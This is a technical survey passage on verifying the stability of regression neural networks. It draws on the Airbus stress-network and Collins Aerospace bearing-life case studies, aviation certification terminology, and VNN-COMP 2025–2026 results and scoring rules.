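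Their two regression datasets show a trade-off, but their stability requirement makes one likely. Suppose that a standardised output is exactly a1x1 + … + anxn, and that the inputs are independent and also standardised. The squares of the coefficients then sum to 1. If every input can move by ε, the output range is |a1| + … + |an| times as wide as the input range. This factor equals 1 only if a single input affects the output. With five equally important inputs it is √5, or about 2.24, so the penalty would apply even to an exact model. The error rose by half on the aerofoil data, which have five inputs. A looser limit might have reduced accuracy much less.

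A stability penalty can help or hurt, depending on why nearby inputs have different labels. Suppose two training inputs are 0.1 apart and have labels 0.2 and −0.2. A network that fits both needs a slope of 4 between them. If training limits the slope to 1, the predictions can differ by at most 0.1, and the best compromise is 0.05 and −0.05.

If the true value is 0 at both inputs and the labels differ only because of measurement noise, the limit reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.05. If the labels are exact and the quantity does change that steeply, the same limit raises the error from 0 to 0.15. The penalty affects the network the same way in both cases, so developers need repeated measurements, held-out data or knowledge of the physics to tell which case they have.

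When a reference is available, training can avoid much of this conflict by penalising the range of f(x) − r(x) instead of the range of f(x). In the worked example with r = 2·x2, this would penalise the errors of up to 0.5 near the corners but not the correct slope. None of the regression experiments above used this penalty.

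## Industrial case studies in aviation and environmental monitoring

Several groups have verified regression networks built for practical tasks. The most detailed study, from Airbus, shows that exact search can handle a network of realistic size. It also shows how much the verdict depends on the tolerance.

### The Airbus stress networks

Aircraft maintenance is often planned for the worst case, on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar flight history. Calculating each aircraft's fatigue separately would avoid unnecessary maintenance, but the structural simulations take too long to run on every aircraft's flight data. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore studied networks that approximate the simulation. Each network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was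 preparing for use.

Airbus engineers had previously checked stability by sampling random inputs around each test point, which took a lot of computation and could miss violations. The new requirement lets each load vary by up to 5% of its own value. The tolerance for each stress depends on the nominal prediction:

δ = 1 if |f(x0)| ≤ 10
δ = 0.05·|f(x0)| if |f(x0)| > 10

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie" because, when graphed, the limits are flat in the middle (the "knot") and spread apart on both sides (the "wings").

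| Nominal prediction | Tolerance δ | δ as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10.1 | 0.505 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |

The tolerance drops from 1 to 0.5 just after the predicted stress passes 10, and returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. A change of 0.8 is therefore acceptable at a nominal stress of 10 or 20 but not at 15. Using the larger of 1 and 5% of the prediction as the tolerance would remove this jump.

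Because the input noise is a percentage of each load's own value, a load of zero cannot vary. The networks take normalised loads, and if the normalisation subtracts an average, 5% of the normalised value is not 5% of the physical load. A large load close to its average would then hardly vary.

### Attacks first, proofs second, exact search last

The Airbus pipeline checks each test point in up to three stages. It starts with gradient attacks on the 81 outputs. If they all fail, it uses CROWN to try to prove that every output stays within its tolerance. Only points that remain undecided go to an exact MILP solver. The table gives results for 1,000 test points on two networks, one that Airbus trained for 2 epochs and one that it trained for 500.

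| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack found a counterexample | 442 | 448 |
| CROWN proved stability | 554 | 529 |
| Exact search proved stability | 4 | 23 |
| Time for the whole pipeline | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for exact search alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The pipeline gave the same complete answer as exact search but was 16 times faster on the first network and 3.4 times faster on the second. Much of the speedup on the first network came from the attacks, because without them the solver had to find counterexamples for the unstable points itself. Leaving out CROWN made much less difference, because the exact verifier begins with its own bound propagation, which settled all but four of the points where the attacks had found no counterexample.

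This order suits networks with many unstable points. Ducoffe and colleagues expect the running time to rise as they make the networks more stable, since fewer points will fail quickly and more will need a proof. Longer training also made the proofs harder. CROWN left 4 points undecided on the 2-epoch network and 23 on the 500-epoch network, where exact search alone took four times as long.

More stable networks may also need stronger attacks, many of which exist only for classifiers. In later slides on the same project, Ducoffe shows how to reuse them by turning the tolerance into a classification problem with three scores. If the accepted range for an output y runs from l to u, the scores are

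s0 = min(y − l, u − y)
s1 = l − y
s2 = y − u

When y is between l and u, s0 is positive and the other two are negative, so the label is class 0. If y rises above u, s2 becomes positive and the label changes to class 2, and if y falls below l, the label changes to class 1. An attack that changes the label has therefore moved y outside the tolerance.

### Is the network or the tolerance at fault?

A point fails if any one of its 81 outputs fails, so about 44% of points can fail even when each output rarely does. If all outputs failed equally often and independently, a failure rate of 0.72% per output would be enough. In practice, attacks succeeded much more often on some outputs than on others, and Ducoffe and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether the system needs outputs that fail systematically.

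Longer training did not improve stability. The network trained for 500 epochs failed at six more points than the one trained for 2. Comparing networks trained for 50 and 2,000 epochs led to the same conclusion, although some outputs became more stable and others less. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that developers should include stability in the training objective.

The requirement may also be too strict. Counterexamples appeared mainly when the nominal prediction was above 10, where the tolerance drops to 5% of the prediction, and almost never at or below 10, where the tolerance is at least 10%. As shown earlier, even an exact model can fail a 5% limit under 5% input noise if the loads partly cancel. Ducoffe and colleagues call for a study of whether looser limits would be acceptable.

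Their results do not separate the two causes, but the original simulation could. Suppose an attack moves a prediction from 15 to 16.2, where the tolerance is 0.75. An engineer can run the simulation at both the original and the perturbed input. If the simulated stress rises from 15.1 to 16.2, the network's output should change by about that much, and no accurate network can meet the requirement at this point. If the stress rises only from 15.1 to 15.3, the network overstates the effect. Checking all 442 rejected points this way would take at most 884 simulations. A small rise in simulated stress would not prove that the tolerance is achievable, because the true stress might move further at some other input in the region.

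Ducoffe reports that about 40% of the outputs were problematic and describes two ways to train the network for stability. One adds attacked inputs to the training data, labelled with either the original stress or the network's own prediction, which is moved back inside the tolerance if necessary. Neither label comes from a new simulation, so both assume that the true stress stays within the tolerance. If it does not, the network learns a false relationship between load and stress.

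The other method uses bound propagation during training and penalises any part of the guaranteed output range that lies outside the tolerance. Ducoffe's team used it to train separate networks for five problematic outputs. The share of test points that attacks could break fell by 5–10% compared with the earlier models. This modest gain is only weak evidence that the tolerance causes some of the failures, since a better training method might reduce them further.

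### From 1,000 points to a fleet

The Airbus study is good evidence that complete verification is feasible on a real engineering task. Although the network has 216 inputs, the pipeline reached a definite result for each test point in at most a few minutes.

Verifying stability at the test points does not guarantee it at any other point. If the test points are a random sample of the loads that aircraft experience, however, the results can be used to estimate how often a network is stable in operation. For the 2-epoch network, the share of stable points is between about 53% and 59%, with 95% confidence. A network that passed at all 1,000 test points could still be unstable at up to 0.3% of inputs. These estimates no longer apply if an ageing fleet or a new route produces loads unlike those in the test set.

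Verifying each prediction as the network makes it would avoid relying on a sample. The pipeline averaged about 0.02 seconds per point on the first network and 0.32 seconds on the second, which is fast enough for maintenance planning on the ground. A system that did this would need a rule for unstable predictions, such as running the full simulation.

### The remaining life of bearings

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a joint project with Collins Aerospace on formal methods. The project studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The project used formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and statistical methods to help assess the quality of the data.

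In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) verify the stability of an estimator, a deep convolutional network that reads condition indicators (measures of wear) over a window of time. They note that "stability" has a different meaning in control theory, where it usually describes whether a system settles down after a disturbance.

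They also formalise monotonicity, the requirement that more wear never raises the predicted life. The term can also describe the network's data. A condition indicator is monotonic if its values keep rising through the time window, whatever the network predicts.

Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible input. Kirov and colleagues make the problem manageable by replacing each global property with local ones around the points of the test dataset. They write the local properties as linear constraints, which existing verification tools accept.

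Checking a local property can miss violations of the global one. For monotonicity, a simple local version compares each more worn input only with x0. Suppose the network predicts 10 months at x0, 6 months after one unit of extra wear and 9 months after two. Both later predictions are below 10, so the local property holds, even though the predicted life rises by 3 months between them. Adding more test points would help only if one of them lay near the rise. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to bound how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

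Their verification method combines abstract interpretation, which bounds the output over a whole region, with simulation, which runs the network on individual inputs to search for a violation. This resembles the first two Airbus stages. If the bounds are too loose and simulation finds no counterexample, these two steps leave the point undecided, whereas the Airbus pipeline passes it to an exact solver.

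*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides the trained networks, example properties, test data and procedures for generating new properties, so other researchers can repeat the checks or try a different tolerance. The annual tool competition has used the networks since 2022.

In its assessment of ForMuLA, EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several certification objectives, and that the bearing study gave concrete evidence of how. But the tools still have the scaling problem mentioned earlier, and the project does not recommend any particular tool.

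In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) argued that developers could begin with functions whose failure has little effect, or with simple networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a known range. He excluded camera images and expected complex networks to be unable to meet the assurance objectives for now. The 216 loads of the Airbus network fall between simple sensor inputs and camera images, because each load is a single number but there are far too many to cover the whole input domain densely.

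Cofer also describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network in which Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, checked properties over whole ranges of flight situations rather than at test points. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

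### River temperatures

The water-temperature study by Mohr and colleagues applies the same methods to a smaller problem. They trained networks to predict the temperature of six streams in Germany, which affects how much oxygen the water holds and which species can live there. They argue that comparing predictions with past observations is not enough to judge a network, so they also examined its robustness to input changes, the lowest and highest temperatures it can predict, and the influence of each input.

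Output bounds can help with each of these questions if the input region is chosen to match. A small box around one day's readings tests local stability. A box covering all realistic conditions bounds the temperatures the network could predict under those conditions, and a box in which only one input varies bounds that input's influence. If the bounds for all realistic conditions reached 60 °C, either the network would make absurd predictions for some inputs or the bounds would be too loose. Searching for an input that produces such a prediction would help to determine which.

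Even after normalisation, one radius may not suit every input variable. Suppose developers scale each variable to run from 0 to 1, with air temperatures from −10 to 30 °C, river flows from 0 to 200 cubic metres per second and days from 1 to 365. A radius of ε = 0.01 then means 0.4 °C, 2 cubic metres per second and about three and a half days. The first two could be plausible measurement errors. But nobody measures the date with an error of several days, so its radius should be zero unless the aim is to study the effect of the season. This scaling also puts 31 December and 1 January at opposite ends of the range, so a small box around one never includes the other.

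The right tolerance depends on how people use the forecast. An error of 1 °C may be harmless in a study of seasonal trends but important on a hot day, when the water is close to the highest temperature a fish species can survive.

### What "stability" means in aviation guidance

The aviation studies are also meant to inform certification, but the relevant documents define their terms differently. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly developing a standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. Cofer explained that the 2023 draft separated three questions about a trained model, each of which refers to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

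Generalisation concerns new inputs between the training points inside this domain. Stability concerns whether small disturbances around the training points can cause large output deviations. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the domain, and resembles the abnormal-input tests already required for ordinary aviation software.

EASA distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the trained model. Learning algorithm stability is how much the trained network would change if the training data changed slightly, which cannot be established by a proof about one trained network. Le and Cao's digit classifiers illustrate the problem, since changing only the random seed produced very different shares of provably robust inputs. Trained model stability is close to the output-deviation requirements discussed here, and Ducoffe and colleagues say that EASA lists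 local stability as one of its robustness properties.

EASA also uses "robustness" more broadly than the draft standard does. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) explains that EASA's guidelines apply the word to many kinds of changed input, including rare cases, outliers, inputs from outside the expected distribution and deliberate attacks. It is the final report of a research project that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out for EASA. It also warns that other documents, such as the ISO/IEC standards, may use the term differently.

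| Document | Stability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, as described by Cofer | Response to small disturbances around training points | Response near the boundary of the operational domain |
| EASA's guidance, as described by EASA and the MLEAP Consortium | Property of the learning algorithm or of the trained model | Response to many kinds of changed input |
| ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods (24029-2) | Extent to which an output stays the same | The overall subject, which includes stability and sensitivity |

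The MLEAP Consortium's own project adds another meaning, which is whether a model's performance is stable when its inputs are noisy. The output can still move when performance is stable. For example, if noise moves a prediction from 1 unit below the true value to 1 unit above it, the error stays the same size but the output has moved by 2 units.

A proof of local stability therefore meets only part of aviation guidance. It provides little information about accuracy between data points, which Clavière addresses with an error bound for each cell. It also applies to the trained model, while the aircraft or maintenance system runs an implementation of that model. In the draft process that Cofer outlined, developers must show separately that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties and performs correctly on the target hardware.

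### Rules that are still drafts

Neither EASA's rules nor the joint standard is final. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and released the next version in June 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the new version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems with advanced automation. Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, list Issue 3 as open for comments (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, 2026).

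The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is preparing regulations separately. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan reports that the public comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The joint standard has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

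The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for development and certification approval in the 2025 consultation to "development and assurance considerations" in EUROCAE's current description. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and a separate document on use cases by 30 June 2027, so developers may have the standard several months before the accompanying examples.

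## What tool competitions show about regression problems

The bearing networks from Collins Aerospace also serve as test problems in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Researchers have held it every year since 2020 to compare verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools competed on up to 3,618 problems. Most problems involve classifiers, but 438 problems, in six sets in the main track, involve networks with real-valued outputs.

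### Rules and scoring

A problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Tool developers and outside groups propose sets of problems. A set enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and otherwise goes to an extended track. Developers choose the settings for their own tools, and the organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct answers. Speed earns no extra points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100, which gives a set of 21 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080.

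The organisers usually don't know whether a requirement holds. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. Nobody checks the proofs, so a tool that wrongly reports a requirement as satisfied gets full marks unless a rival finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that proofs others can check are a longer-term goal for the competition.

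### What the real-valued problems ask

| Problem set | Inputs | What the output must do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life | 400–800 | Stay near its nominal value, respect a trend, or stay in a range | Deviation bound, monotonicity or fixed range |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | Stay near the correct value, or rise with the input | Error bound or monotonicity |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | Keep violations of grid limits small | Limit on a consequence of the prediction |
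| LinearizeNN | 4 | Stay close to a linear function of the inputs | Distance from a reference |
| cGAN | 5 | Match a requested distance | Error bound |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | Stay on one side of a threshold | One-sided fixed limit |

The remaining-life robustness problems change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity problems shift inputs by 5% to 20% from a test point. The "if-then" problems require the predicted life to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges.

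NN4Sys covers networks that replace parts of computer systems. A learned index predicts where a database stores a record, a cardinality network estimates how many records match a query, and an adaptive-bitrate network helps a video service choose the picture quality. The requirement for a learned index bounds its prediction error: every input in one interval must give an output in another. The other two kinds have both error bounds and monotonicity requirements, under which the larger of two inputs must give the larger output. A real learned index is a tree of small networks, but the tools could not handle the switch from one network to the next. The proposers trained a single larger network instead, so a proof about the larger network does not cover the original design.

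For the power-grid network of ml4acopf, whose inputs are the active and reactive load, the requirements limit four kinds of violation:

- a mismatch between the power entering and leaving a connection point
- too much power on a transmission line
- a generator running outside its range
- a voltage outside its range

LinearizeNN uses the aircraft taxiing controller described earlier. Two of its inputs give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two vary the appearance of the camera image. In the cGAN set, the inputs are the requested distance to a vehicle and four noise values that change the generated scene. TLLVerifyBench has no application, and its networks compute a maximum of minima of linear functions. Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the proposer drew the threshold and its direction at random.

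Of these requirements, only the remaining-life robustness problems concern local stability in the sense used here, and Ladner and colleagues do not report separate results for them. The competition is therefore limited evidence about output-deviation bounds specifically, but better evidence about the tools, because most of the other requirements also reduce to limits on an output over a box of inputs.

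### Results in 2026 and 2025

The table gives the best result on each set, with the numbers of proofs and violations in brackets. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Problem set | Problems | Best in 2026 | Tools with that result | Best in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life | 62 | 62 (45 + 17) | 7 | 62 (39 + 23) |
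| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 (194 + 0) | 1 | 194 (194 + 0) |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 (62 + 6) | 1 | 63 (58 + 5) |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 (59 + 1) | 9 | 60 (59 + 1) |
| cGAN | 21 | 20 (8 + 12) | 2 | 21 (9 + 12) |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 32 (20 + 12) | 5 | 32 (15 + 17) |

α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bound propagation with branch and bound, had the best result on every set and settled 436 of the 438 problems. Vibecheck settled 424. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. PyRAT settled 376 and NeuralSAT 339.

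Not every change in the results since 2025 reflects better tools. The proposers of the remaining-life benchmark pick test points at random, which probably explains why 45 requirements held in 2026 and 39 in 2025. PyRAT settled 40 NN4Sys problems in 2025 and 163 in 2026, but it also moved to a machine with a graphics processor, which it didn't have before. The new version of the cGAN set may be harder for some tools, since nnenum settled 17 problems in 2025 and only one in 2026.

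The results also show how much these problems depend on splitting, which means dividing a problem into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It proved 14 of the 59 LinearizeNN requirements that hold, 17 of the 62 that α,β-CROWN proved on ml4acopf, and 26 of the 194 on NN4Sys. The leading tools proved most of the rest by splitting.

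The perfect score on NN4Sys warrants some caution. No tool found a violation in that benchmark in either year, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would also have scored 100. The α,β-CROWN team also helped propose the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN is the only tool that settled all of it.

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 200 problems in the four sets written only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained descriptions of these sets, but the name of one refers to monotonicity in ACAS Xu. All 50 requirements in that set were violated, so it tested only the search for counterexamples.

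### Are regression problems easier?

The best results on some classifiers were much lower. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 38 of 60 on image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Much of the gap comes from how the proposers chose the problems, so it is weak evidence that regression is easier to verify.

To choose the 60 competition problems, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 candidates with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tool settled all but 5% of them. The proposer then chose 18 of the 60 problems from those failures and another 18 from candidates that had needed more than 100 seconds. In the competition, the time limits averaged at most six minutes. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. The script for the remaining-life set applies no such filter and draws points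 at random from a test dataset.

The problems also differ in how many inputs vary. The largest cGAN network has about 68 million parameters, far more than the 2.5 to 3.8 million of the CIFAR-100 networks, but it has only five inputs. A tool can cut a five-dimensional box into small pieces, which is much harder to do with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 image. Classifiers with few inputs were just as easy for the best tools. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which have 5 inputs, and all 1,080 problems on text classifiers with 30 inputs.

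The ml4acopf results also suggest that networks with many inputs are harder to verify. The ml4acopf networks have up to 402 inputs, and PyRAT settled only 40 of the 69 problems, although sines, cosines and other curved functions also make these networks difficult.

A problem's difficulty also depends on its limits. A random threshold, as in TLLVerifyBench, often lies far from the network's highest or lowest output, so a tool can settle the problem with a loose bound. An engineer's δ may be only slightly above the true deviation, in which case the tool needs a tight bound. To compare label requirements and tolerances fairly, researchers would have to test both on the same network and input region, with the same slack. None of the benchmark sets that Ladner and colleagues describe allows this comparison. Still, the scores show that general-purpose tools can settle many real-valued requirements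 without special methods for regression.

### Counterexamples within 0.0001 of the limit

In 2025, the organisers found that rounding could make a network's output for the same counterexample differ between machines, so an input that violated a requirement on one machine might narrowly satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no allowance and once with an allowance of 0.000001.

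The choice of whether to include an allowance had a large effect on the scores for the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Without one, a tool called NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so both "satisfied" and "violated" counted as correct on at least 19 problems. With the allowance, NNV received 19 penalties and fell from first place on this set to last.

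The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers then recompute the output with a fixed version of the software, and there are three possible results:

- If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but refutes nobody.
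- If it misses by more, the answer counts as wrong.

Suppose the tolerance in the worked example is δ = 1.50005. The largest deviation is 1.5, so the requirement holds. Suppose also that one tool proves this and another submits (1, 0.75) as a counterexample. The deviation at that point is only 0.00005 below δ, which is close enough for the scoring to accept the counterexample, so both tools get 10 points even though the second answer is false.

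Something like this seems to have happened in the extended track, in a set of 50 problems named after adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 and reported 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. Vibecheck must therefore have reported a violation on at least one problem that α,β-CROWN reported as proved, yet no tool received a penalty.

A difference of 0.0001 is small between a classifier's scores, which have no physical meaning, but its importance in a regression network depends on the output's units. If the network predicts temperature in degrees Celsius, 0.0001 is far too small to matter. If it predicts remaining life and an output of 1 stands for 10,000 hours, 0.0001 is one hour. If that prediction may move by up to 5 hours, an input that moves it by 4.5 hours meets the requirement but would still earn full points as a counterexample.

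The allowance is therefore a scoring rule, and engineers should not copy it into a safety requirement. They can recompute each counterexample on the deployed software and compare the deviation with δ in physical units. Rounding may still put an output extremely close to the limit on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed software version makes such cases repeatable but does not settle which answer is right.

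### Ranges inferred from samples

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the input region evenly. It then optimises from the points with the highest and lowest outputs to push the output further up and down. If it finds a violation, it returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, it treats the highest and lowest outputs found as the ends of the output range. If that range meets the requirement, it reports the requirement as satisfied, an answer that the tool's own description calls "high-confidence but unsound".

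Sampling always gives a range that lies inside the true range, whereas bound propagation gives one that contains it. Suppose the search in the worked example got stuck and found no output above 1.4 or below −1.4. SobolBox would then wrongly accept δ = 1.45, since the output reaches 1.5. α-CROWN's bound of 1.667 is further from 1.5, but it would only leave δ = 1.45 undecided.

Sampling did well on problems with very few inputs. In 2026, SobolBox answered all 32 TLLVerifyBench problems and all 60 LinearizeNN problems without a penalty. On cGAN, which has five inputs, it got 19 answers right and 2 wrong. In both wrong cases, other tools showed that the requirement was violated, so SobolBox had presumably reported it as satisfied. The two mistakes took 300 points off its score, leaving −110, which counts as 0.

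A tool can avoid a penalty for a "satisfied" answer without having proved it. In 2025, SobolBox came second on ml4acopf and got credit for reporting 54 requirements as satisfied, though it proved none of them. On that year's text classifiers, it got credit for 795 "satisfied" answers when the scoring gave counterexamples no tolerance. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of the limit, 382 of those answers counted as wrong.
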